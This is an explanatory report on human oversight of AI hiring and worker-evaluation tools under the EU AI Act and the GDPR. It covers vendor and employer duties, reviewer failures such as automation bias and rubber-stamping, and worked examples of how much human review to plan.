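# Human oversight of AI recommendations in hiring and worker evaluation under the EU AI Act

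## How AI recommendations enter hiring and worker evaluation

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, score interviews and rate current workers. Most of these employers say that the software's output is advice and that a person makes the decision. Human oversight means that this person actually checks the output and is free to decide differently. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, requires such oversight for high-risk systems, which are subject to its main duties. Most AI tools for selecting and evaluating workers are classed as high-risk.

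The Act divides responsibility between a provider and a deployer. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In hiring, this is usually a software vendor. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, which here means the employer or a recruitment agency. Below, a "recommendation" is any output meant to inform a decision about a person, whether it is a score, a rank, a shortlist, a rejection flag or a written assessment. The "reviewer" is the person whose job is to check it.

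### From the job advert to the dismissal

At the start of hiring, AI tools draft job adverts, spread them through job platforms and social networks, and match vacancies with job seekers, according to the Council of Europe's *Key AI use cases*. The output is an advert, a choice of where to place it, or a list of people to approach. A reviewer can read the advert and the list, but can't identify from the employer's records the suitable people who never saw the advert.

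Screening comes next, and use of the tools is concentrated at this stage. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* reports the results, which are based on what employers volunteered, not on an audit. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, these employers tended to use the tools early, before an applicant had dealt with any person. Some tools scored and ranked CVs and written applications. Others used an applicant's performance in behavioural games or psychometric tests to measure fit for the role.

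The ICO also saw "kill questions", which are yes-or-no questions about requirements such as the legal right to work in the UK or a qualification needed for the job. A wrong answer ends the application. The ICO does not treat this result as a decision, because the filter applies a fixed rule without evaluating the applicant. This distinction also matters in the EU, because the AI Act covers AI systems but not all software that follows a rule.

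At the interview stage, tools score written answers or transcripts of spoken ones, and some predict a personality type from the language, tone and content of an applicant's speech on video. A few employers have a chatbot conduct the whole interview.

People still mostly make the final choice. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a UK body for organisations that recruit students and school leavers, asked its members who assesses applicants at each step. In-person interviews, group tasks, role play and case studies were 94 to 100% fully human, according to the ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025). Only applicants who passed the earlier steps reach these assessments.

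Employers can also use related software to manage people after hiring them. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management as software, with or without AI, that takes over all or part of a task managers used to do. Some of this software gives instructions or monitors activity. The software that evaluates workers sets their targets, rewards good performance, sanctions poor performance and keeps leaderboards. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes systems in the EU that benchmark workers against each other, assign tasks according to customer ratings, and cancel shifts based on performance scores. A manager deciding on a promotion might receive a rating or a list of internal candidates, while one considering a dismissal might receive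 a ranking of the team or an alert that someone has fallen below target.

### What the reviewer receives

The form of a recommendation largely settles what kind of checking is possible.

One way to rank job applicants borrows a method from search engines, which Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. A language model converts the job description and each CV into long lists of numbers that represent their content. The software then calculates how closely each CV's numbers point in the same direction as the job description's, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions coincide. It sorts the CVs by that figure, and the employer looks at the top of the list, which was the top 10% in the simulation. The rank therefore measures how much a CV resembles the job description. This resemblance has something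 to do with ability, but an applicant who borrows the job description's wording may rank higher without being any better at the job.

A ranked list shows only the order of the applicants. The first applicant may be unsuitable, and the tenth and eleventh may be almost equally suitable. The reviewer has to decide how far down the list to read, unless someone has already set a cut-off score or rank below which no person sees the application.

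Suitability or "fit" scores look more absolute. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes them as a common output of recruitment tools, often shown on a dashboard. The recruiter sets weights for features such as being adaptable or resourceful, and the software scores each applicant's answers or test results accordingly. To check a score of 62, a reviewer therefore needs to know what went into it and whether the weights suited the job. Predicted personality types are even harder to check, because a reviewer can compare a claim about someone's experience with the CV, but no document shows whether an applicant is "resourceful".

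When software flags someone for rejection, the reviewer has to look for reasons to keep them, which means opening a file that seems closed. If the flag takes effect automatically, no one reviews it, although someone could in theory have done so.

Written summaries are a newer form of AI recommendation. Recruiters use AI to condense lengthy responses from applicants, according to People Matters' *52% of recruiters use AI tools*, an article on a report by the hiring company Willo. Even without a score, a summary can influence the decision because it determines what the reviewer reads. Reviewers can catch a false statement fairly easily by comparing the summary with the original, but omissions are harder to notice. If the model leaves out the two years an applicant spent running a night shift, nothing in the summary shows that they are missing. Checking a summary properly requires reading the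 original, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

### Two ways a recommendation can be wrong

An AI recommendation can be wrong about a person's ability, and it can treat groups of people unequally. These faults often occur together, but a tool can have only one of them, so a reviewer who checks for just one will miss the other.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them could do it well. The tool forwards the 25 with the highest scores, of whom 14 are suitable. The other 11 are wrongly forwarded candidates. The six suitable people among the 75 the tool did not forward are missed candidates.

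The reviewer is more likely to discover the wrongly forwarded candidates than the missed ones. The reviewer reads all 25 forwarded files anyway and will probably notice many of the 11 errors among them, though this takes some time. Nobody has a reason to open the rejected files, and finding each of the six missed candidates means reading about a dozen of them. An employer can use such a tool for years and be pleased with the people it hires without ever learning about the candidates it missed.

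Suppose the 20 suitable applicants were ten men and ten women. If the six missed candidates are three men and three women, the tool misjudges ability equally often in both groups. If they are one man and five women, the tool makes the same number of mistakes but forwards nine of the ten suitable men and only five of the ten suitable women. The parity ratio divides one group's selection rate by another's among comparable candidates. Here it is 0.5 divided by 0.9, or about 0.56, where 1 would mean equal rates. Each of the five rejections may look defensible on its own, so the pattern is visible only when someone compares them.

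Wilson and Caliskan found unequal treatment of this kind when they attached different names to the same CVs. The three older language models in their simulation favoured white-associated names in about 85% of tests.

### How reviewers go wrong

A reviewer can correct a bad recommendation with an override, a decision that differs from what the tool recommended. But reviewers can also make mistakes, either by overriding a correct recommendation or by accepting a wrong one.

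Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For example, a recruiter might read the CV of a nurse with exactly the experience the ward needs, see a score of 38 out of 100, and trust the score over the CV, concluding that something must be wrong with the application. In a University of Washington experiment reported by HR Dive, participants followed even severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time.

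The opposite failure is distrust of good machine advice, which researchers often call algorithm aversion. For example, a hiring manager sees the tool rank one obviously weak applicant first, then ignores its rankings and goes back to picking people from familiar universities, even though the tool was right more often than the manager is.

Selective adherence, which means following a recommendation only when it fits one's own stereotypes or preferences, is harder to spot because the reviewer seems to be exercising judgement. For example, a warehouse manager who believes that young men make the best loaders might accept a low score for a woman of 50 but recheck the file and override the same score for a man of 25. The manager's overall override rate might still look acceptable.

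Rubber-stamping is the routine approval of recommendations without assessing the case. Unlike automation bias, it does not require the reviewer to trust the tool; being short of time is enough. The ICO describes an employer whose tool marks every applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked to reject the applicants. The same recruitment round can therefore give successful applicants a real human assessment while rejecting others without one.

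### How many employers use these tools, and how often a person decides

Across the EU, 20.0% of enterprises used AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat data on data.europa.eu. The share using it to hire in 2025 was therefore at most about 20%.

The staffing company Randstad (2025) has more detailed figures for Germany from a regular survey it runs with the ifo institute, an economic research institute. The survey for the third quarter of 2025 covered 538 HR managers. Among firms that use AI in recruiting, 70% use it to write job adverts and 55% to place them. Fewer use it to assess applicants, with 33% using it to analyse CVs or questionnaires, 31% to make a pre-selection, and about 6% to hold chatbot interviews. CV analysis is more common among large firms (47%) than small ones (23%).

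In the United States, SHRM, the professional association for HR staff, found in December 2025 that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting, while 54% did not use it in HR and had no plans to in 2026. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. These figures are only a rough guide, because they are unweighted answers from SHRM's own panel and SHRM sells training in AI for HR. The report also gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Since large employers also tend to receive more applications, the share of applicants who encounter AI in recruiting is probably higher than the share of employers who use it.

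By comparison, 73% of US employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*. MyPerfectResume, a company that sells help with CVs, got this figure by polling 1,000 HR employees on an online panel, as its *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* explains. The gap between this figure and SHRM's 27% may partly be due to differences in what respondents counted as use.

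Managers report algorithmic evaluation of current workers more often than workers do. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports on a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, an average of 35% said that their firms had tools to evaluate workers, compared with about 90% in the United States and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, tools that reward good performance (23%) were more common than tools that sanction poor performance (14%). In the Joint Research Centre's survey of workers, which covered all member states in 2024 and 2025, algorithms allocated schedules for 24% of EU workers and tasks for 21%, while automated evaluation was much rarer. A manager may know of a tool that is used on only some of the staff, and both surveys count software that contains no AI, so neither survey can be used to determine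 how many people the AI Act's rules on worker evaluation will cover.

The least certain figure is how often a person makes the decision. The ISE's survey is the most careful attempt to measure this, partly because it separates preset rules from AI that learns from data. It drew on 155 employers with over 1.8 million applications between them, according to *Early careers recruitment in 2025* (Isherwood, 2025). Researchers at the University of Derby analysed the answers. Full automation reached 57% for numerical reasoning tests and 53% for situational judgement tests. AI working alone was uncommon, at 15% for game-based assessments and 8% for other psychometric tests. People and systems shared the work most often in strengths-based aptitude tests, at 42%.

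Industry polls conflict on how much employers let AI reject candidates. In a 2026 survey by the CV-writing company Resume Genius, only 6% of hiring managers said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review (CPA Practice Advisor, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). In a 2025 poll by the job-search site Resume.org, 35% said that they reject candidates on AI recommendations at any stage, and another 39% said that they do so at the initial stages (HCAMag, *AI could run hiring processes by end of 2026, poll suggests*). The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, which found that 37% automated rejections entirely.

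Better sampling would not fully correct these numbers. Most of the employers who spoke with the ICO believed their tools only supported a human decision, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that the tools were making the decisions in practice. A survey that asks employers whether a person makes the decision will record all of these employers as answering yes.

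## What Articles 14 and 26 require of vendors and employers

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a vendor has to classify its product first. An employer should know the classification before buying the product.

### Which tools count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and point 4 covers employment. Point 4(a) covers AI meant for recruiting or selecting people, including targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers AI meant for decisions about working terms, promotion or termination. It also covers AI that monitors or evaluates workers, or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits.

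The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, contains the most detailed reading of these categories. According to the draft, a product's class depends only on the purpose its provider gives it, and human involvement "has no effect". One of the Commission's examples is a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces scores, a "top 5" or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can override the tool, but it is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. A vendor therefore can't avoid Article 14 by promising that a person will decide.

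The Commission likewise reads a "decision" about a worker in point 4(b) to include one that a manager formally takes while relying significantly on the software. This covers, for example, a law firm's system that scores associates on billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails, then uses the score to allocate client work. Point 4(b) does not cover a tool that assigns tasks by availability or by who holds a forklift permit, or one that shows sales figures only to the worker concerned.

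Article 6(3) contains an exception for tools that do not materially influence a decision. To qualify, a tool must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

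The Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews, checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register, or organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database. Software that polishes the wording of a promotion report also qualifies, provided the manager has already finished the evaluation. None of these tools rates anyone. In the Commission's view, software that scores or ranks does more than a procedural task, and software that makes a specific recommendation about a case does more than prepare for the assessment.

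The exception also excludes any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Ranking applicants by suitability fits that definition almost perfectly, so most of the tools employers use for screening cannot qualify for the exception.

An employer that buys software to check its own reviewers for bias may end up with a second high-risk system if that software profiles them. The Commission would exempt a tool that audits anonymised records of past hiring decisions for signs of bias. It would not exempt a tool that looks for deviations while recruitment is still under way and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that tool profiles the recruiters.

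Tools that only summarise applications are harder to classify. The Commission counts qualitative judgements about a candidate as evaluation, but not the display of an unaltered employment history. A tool that describes someone as a strong match in its summary is therefore probably high-risk. A neutral summary does not rate the candidate but can still influence the decision, and the draft's hiring examples do not make clear whether a tool that produces one is high-risk.

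Under Article 25(1), an employer takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An HR department that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs could be in this position. The chatbot's maker may also be responsible, even if its terms of service exclude hiring. The European Commission considers such an exclusion insufficient if the maker's marketing promotes that use.

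The simplest yes-or-no filters may fall outside these rules, but a vendor can't assume its product does just because it doesn't learn from data. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists reasoning from rules written by human experts among the techniques that can make software an AI system.

The Act bans a few tools regardless of human oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the prohibited practices, with effect from February 2025. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices extend this ban to recruitment. An employer therefore can't use a tool that infers nervousness from an applicant's face, even if a recruiter checks the result.

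The classification guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still seemed to be a draft in early December 2026, although the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that the Commission adopted its final transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026. The Commission has also promised guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements, and those guidelines matter more to anyone designing a review.

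### What Article 14 asks of the vendor

Article 14 is a design rule that the provider must meet. The 2026 amendments did not change its wording, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows.

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In hiring, the right at stake is usually the right not to suffer discrimination. Oversight must address risks from foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider can foresee that busy recruiters will read only the top of a ranked list, so it has to take this habit into account.

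Article 14(3) allows the provider to build an oversight measure into the product or identify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, a vendor could program its dashboard to hide the score until the recruiter has read the CV, or it could instruct employers to have recruiters read the CV first. Either option is acceptable if the measure is proportionate to the risk. The second costs the vendor much less, but it depends entirely on whether the employer's recruiters follow the instruction.

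Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its reviewers, "as appropriate and proportionate". Applied to a tool that ranks CVs, they look like this:

- **(a) Understanding and monitoring the system.** The reviewer knows what the tool can and can't assess, and can notice when it behaves oddly. A vendor might disclose that its scores are unreliable for CVs translated from another language.
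- **(b) Remaining aware of automation bias.** The Act singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, which describes nearly every hiring tool.
- **(c) Interpreting the output correctly.** The reviewer knows, for instance, that a score of 80 means a close textual match with the job description and not an 80% chance of doing the job well.
- **(d) Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output.** The reviewer can do this in any particular case, or decide not to use the tool at all.
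- **(e) Stopping the system.** A stop button makes obvious sense on an industrial robot. In recruitment, the equivalent is a way to halt the ranking, and any automatic rejection emails, before they reach more applicants.

Article 14 requires the provider to supply a system that enables oversight staff to remain aware of their tendency towards automation bias, so a recruiter who trusts a bad score has not breached the article. A paraphrase can easily turn such requirements into duties of the reviewer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), for example, says that oversight staff "should remain aware" of this tendency.

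These four paragraphs do not require a person to check every recommendation. Paragraph 5 does, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers wrote no similar rule for rejecting job applicants. A law firm's analysis, In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, accordingly gives the example of pay-rise software whose overseer does not look at individual decisions and only makes sure that the results stay within a set level of parity. This oversight could reveal unequal treatment of groups, but it would not help an individual worker whom the software had misjudged.

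### What Article 26 asks of the employer

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer, as the system's deployer, must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system in line with the provider's instructions. It must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support, but the terms rule out some familiar arrangements. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission for every override lacks authority. Even an experienced recruiter lacks training if they have never learned what the score measures. Support presumably includes enough time to assess each file properly, which nobody could do for 300 files in an afternoon, but the Act sets no minimum.

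A recent change to the law relaxed the Act's general article on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that deployers of high-risk systems must still meet the more specific requirements of Article 26(2), which include the training duty. A general e-learning course for all staff may therefore satisfy the literacy article but not Article 26(2).

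Employers may organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, but they must follow the instructions for use. If the instructions require a person to read every application before the employer rejects it, skipping this step breaches Article 26. Vague instructions leave the employer with little to follow beyond the general duty to appoint suitable reviewers.

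The remaining duties concern what happens once the tool is running:

- **Input data.** Where the employer controls the data that goes into the system, it must make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose.
- **Monitoring and suspension.** The employer monitors the system on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay and stop using the system.
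- **Logs.** The employer keeps the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
- **Notice.** It tells applicants and workers when it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them. Before introducing such a system at the workplace, it also informs the affected workers and their representatives.

The logs are limited evidence of human review. Article 12 requires logs for remote biometric identification to identify the people who verified each result, but it has no such requirement for hiring tools. An employer could therefore keep all the required logs for six months and still be unable to show who looked at a rejected application, or whether anyone did.

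Article 86 gives people, such as rejected applicants, a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which will be hard to do honestly if its recruiters never opened the applicant's file.

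Some employers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services, so it would cover a public hospital but not an ordinary retailer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

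### One CV-ranking tool in practice

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 400 applications for ten trainee manager posts. It buys a tool that scores each CV out of 100, and its recruiters look at the 60 highest-scoring CVs. The Act would divide the duties between the vendor and the chain roughly as follows.

| Stage | Vendor | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | Classifies and tests the tool, builds the override and stop functions, writes the instructions | Reads the instructions and works out whether it can staff the review they call for |
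| Before the first applicant | Explains what the score measures and where it is unreliable | Appoints and trains reviewers, gives them authority to override, prepares the notice to applicants |
| During recruitment | Collects information on how the tool performs in use | Reviews recommendations, monitors the tool, keeps the logs |
| When something looks wrong | Investigates, then corrects or withdraws the tool | Reports the risk and suspends use |

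Suppose a recruiter notices that a strong applicant scored 41 after taking two years off to look after a child. The recruiter can override that score, an ability described in Article 14(4)(d). If three more such cases turn up, the chain has reason to suspect that the tool marks down people with career breaks, most of whom may be women. Overriding the four scores would not fix that problem, so the chain has to consider whether the tool puts fundamental rights at risk. If it does, Article 26 requires the chain to report the matter and suspend the tool.

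This depends on somebody seeing the low-scoring files, but in this example the recruiters open only the top 60. An applicant who scored 41 would normally be far below the cut-off. The vendor could say it built an override button, and the chain could say it appointed trained recruiters with authority to press it, even though none of them saw the other 340 applicants. Neither article specifies how far down the list a person must look. The best legal argument against this arrangement is that oversight confined to the top of the list can't be "effective" against the risk of wrongly rejecting people, which is the main risk of a screening tool.

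### When the duties start, and who enforces them

The high-risk rules for employment systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the regulation's date as 8 July 2026, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

The postponement is partly due to missing technical standards. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management for AI providers, and the rest were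 still in development.

The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, so it can't yet give anyone this presumption. A vendor that advertises compliance with it is describing its own reading of a text that may change before publication. Even the finished standard would help vendors more than employers, because the presumption covers the design requirements, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

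Tools already on the market may remain exempt for longer. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system placed on the market before a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Commission's draft guidelines and *Frequently Asked Questions* both give the cut-off as 2 August 2026. That was also the original start date of the high-risk rules, which has since been postponed by 16 months. Anyone relying on the exemption should therefore check the cut-off in the amended article.

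The exemption covers deployers as well as providers. An employer could keep using an old CV-ranking tool after December 2027 without having any of the duties in Article 26, as long as the vendor never changes the design significantly. It is unclear how often this will happen, because vendors update their products frequently, and replacing the language model that reads the CVs could well count as a significant change. Public employers have a final deadline in any case, which is 2 August 2030 in the Commission's draft guidelines but 31 December 2030 in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

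Before selling an employment system, the vendor itself assesses whether the product meets the requirements, with no outside body involved. The vendor also decides for itself whether the Article 6(3) exception applies, but if it claims the exception, it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages employers to check the database before buying. An entry claiming the exception should be a warning sign to an employer considering a tool that ranks people.

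National market surveillance authorities check compliance afterwards. They can examine how a vendor classified its system, order the vendor to correct the system, and impose penalties if the vendor misclassified it to avoid the rules. Under Article 99, fines for breaching provider or deployer duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

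### Does the oversight have to work?

An employer could do everything Article 26 requires and still have reviewers who miss most of the tool's mistakes. Whether that employer would be breaking the law is disputed.

Much of the wording of Articles 14 and 26 suggests that vendors and employers must make effective oversight possible, but need not show that it works. Article 14 requires that people *can* oversee the system effectively, and lists five things that reviewers must be "enabled" to do. Article 26 lists what the employer must provide, such as training and authority, without stating what results the oversight must achieve. Article 15, by contrast, requires the provider to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. The Act requires no comparable figure for reviewers, such as the share of wrong recommendations they catch.

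Those who think oversight must work in practice can point to the word "effectively" and to Article 14(2), which says oversight is meant to address the risks that remain after every other safeguard. Oversight that fails to reduce those risks does not serve that purpose. The recital on human oversight, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also describes mechanisms to guide and inform the overseer as an essential part of the system. An interface that in practice leads recruiters to approve everything would be hard to reconcile with that.

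Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act's requirement that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act places this requirement on the provider, although the bias also depends on the work setting, which the employer controls. Awareness is also difficult to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should have regulated the risk of over-reliance directly, and they propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

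The objection is strong because a vendor could display "Remember that this score may be wrong" above every ranking, and a recruiter could read it, agree with it and accept the ranking anyway. The recruiter would be aware of the bias but still subject to it. An authority could easily check that the warning exists, but it would need a test to learn whether the warning changes decisions. Article 14 also names no other failing of reviewers, such as selective adherence, even though a reviewer who overrides the tool only for applicants from a favoured group is using the power that Article 14(4)(d) provides.

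On the wording alone, the narrower reading is probably right for employers, because Article 26 requires suitable reviewers and proper conditions, not a particular success rate. That reading is weaker for vendors. Article 9 requires them to reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level, and a vendor that relies on human reviewers to do part of this needs some reason to believe that they will. Evidence of failure would matter to employers too. If the records show that recruiters approved 5,000 recommendations in a row at four seconds each, their employer will find it hard to argue that they had the necessary support. No court has had to decide the question, because the duties do not yet apply.

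### When a nominal review counts as no review

Until December 2027, the main EU rule on purely formal human review of hiring software is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application can have such effects. The law allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the employer must then offer safeguards that include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

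Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply even if a recruiter confirms each rejection. Under the EU data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and the person has the authority and competence to change the result. The ICO takes a similar view of the managers who rejected red-rated applicants after a glance.

The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. The agency argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about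 a gap in protection, because the applicant could not have used Article 22 against the agency if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision.

The judgment concerned credit, and courts have yet to decide how far it applies to recruitment, but the situations are clearly similar. If an employer rejects nearly everyone who scores below 60, a court could treat the score as the decision, even if a recruiter's name is on every rejection letter. Dutch courts have already applied Article 22 of the GDPR to software that manages drivers in cases against Uber and Ola.

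The GDPR fills part of the gap that the AI Act leaves, because Article 22 of the GDPR protects each individual applicant. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are about the system and the people assigned to it, so a well-organised employer might satisfy them by checking samples and overall selection rates. An employer that carefully checks a tenth of its rejections may oversee the tool well and still have made solely automated decisions about the rest.

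## Choosing what a person reviews and allowing time for it

Articles 14 and 26 do not specify which applications a person must read, so each employer has to decide. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides a set of questions for checking a system against the AI Act. One is where in the process human oversight takes place, such as after each critical step or only at the end. In screening, the answer mostly depends on the cut-off and whether anyone reads the applications below it.

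### One vacancy with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 150 of them are suitable. The tool forwards 150 applications, of which 100 are from suitable candidates. The shortlist contains 50 unsuitable candidates, and the 850 rejections include 50 suitable ones.

Suppose also that a reviewer needs three minutes per file, which is about right for someone who actually reads it. *Application of LLM Agents in Recruitment* (2024) estimated that reading 838 CVs word for word, at an average adult speed of 238 words a minute, would take 31 hours, or about 2.2 minutes each. The remaining 48 seconds are for comparing the CV with the job requirements and recording a decision.

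| What a person reads | Files | Time at three minutes each | Time at ten seconds each | Errors within the reviewer's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 1,000 | 50 hours | 2 hours 47 minutes | All 50 wrongly forwarded and all 50 missed |
| The shortlist | 150 | 7.5 hours | 25 minutes | All 50 wrongly forwarded, none of the missed |
| The shortlist and 50 random rejections | 200 | 10 hours | 33 minutes | All 50 wrongly forwarded, about 3 of the missed |
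| The 50 scores on either side of the cut-off | 100 | 5 hours | 17 minutes | Only errors close to the cut-off |
| Nothing before an automatic rejection | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Reading every application is the only option that gives each applicant a human assessment, which makes it the safest under Article 22 of the GDPR. It suits small pools, since 40 applications take two hours, but 1,000 take more than a working week. The review can also introduce mistakes as well as correct them. Of the 850 people the tool rejected, 800 are unsuitable and 50 are suitable. A reviewer who judged nine out of ten applications correctly would reinstate 45 of the suitable candidates, but also 80 unsuitable ones. Only 36% of the reinstated group would be suitable, compared with two-thirds of the tool's shortlist, so the employer should plan a second review of anyone reinstated.

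Reading only the shortlist takes 7.5 hours but can't help suitable candidates who were left off it. This is defensible if the employer has checked that the cut-off removes only people who clearly can't do the job. Lowering the cut-off brings an employer closer to that position. Forwarding 400 applications instead of 150 would exclude fewer suitable people but increase the reading time to 20 hours.

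Reviewing a random sample of 50 rejections as well takes another 2.5 hours. About 94% of the rejected files belong to unsuitable applicants, so the chance that all 50 do is roughly 0.94 to the power of 50, or just under 5%. The employer has about a 95% chance of finding at least one suitable applicant the tool rejected, and will find three on average. The other 47 stay rejected, so the sample does little for the applicants in this round and mainly helps the employer learn about the tool.

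*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight. Real-time oversight means correcting a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight means watching results over days or weeks, then changing the system or how people use it. Reading the shortlist is real-time oversight, while reviewing a sample of rejections mostly serves systemic oversight.

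A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. Three missed candidates in it would suggest about 51 among all 850 rejections, but the true number could plausibly be from about ten to 140. Even if the tool had missed 48 people, about one sample in twenty would contain none of them. Pooling samples from several vacancies gives a better estimate, provided the tool and its settings stay the same. The employer should also decide in advance what to do if a sample contains a missed candidate, such as having someone read another 100 rejections. Software should draw the sample at random, because a recruiter would probably choose rejections that look familiar.

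In a borderline review, a person reads the files scored close to the cut-off, where the tool's ranking is least informative. An applicant just below the cut-off may be no worse than one just above it, and Gaube and colleagues also mention having a domain expert review borderline cases. If 15 of the 50 missed candidates were among the 50 scores directly below the cut-off, reading those files would take the same 2.5 hours as the random sample and reach five times as many missed candidates. But borderline review only catches near misses, so it would not reach an applicant who got a very low score because they spent two years looking after a child.

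A tool could instead pick out the applicants whose scores are least certain, whether those scores are high or low. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that lists candidates with uncertain rankings separately from those with high ones. When 30 recruiters, HR staff and policy makers discussed it in a workshop, one of them pointed out that recruiters might blame the uncertainty on the candidate instead of the model. Merging the two lists would avoid this.

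Automatic rejection with no review is defensible when an applicant admits to not meeting a fixed and lawful requirement, such as a driving licence for a driver's job, but it's hard to defend when it's based on a suitability score. An employer that automatically rejects applicants based on a score has to fit one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR and provide the safeguards that come with it.

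For a large pool, the best plan is probably to read the shortlist, the 50 files just below the cut-off and 50 random rejections. That takes 12.5 hours, a quarter of the time needed to read every file. But nobody assesses the other 750 or so people, so the GDPR problem remains for each of them.

### Why missed candidates leave no trace

When an employer rejects a good candidate, that person takes a job somewhere else, and the employer never learns how they would have performed.

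*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs alone. The data showed which interviewed applicants got an offer, but not whether the others would have got one if they had been interviewed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

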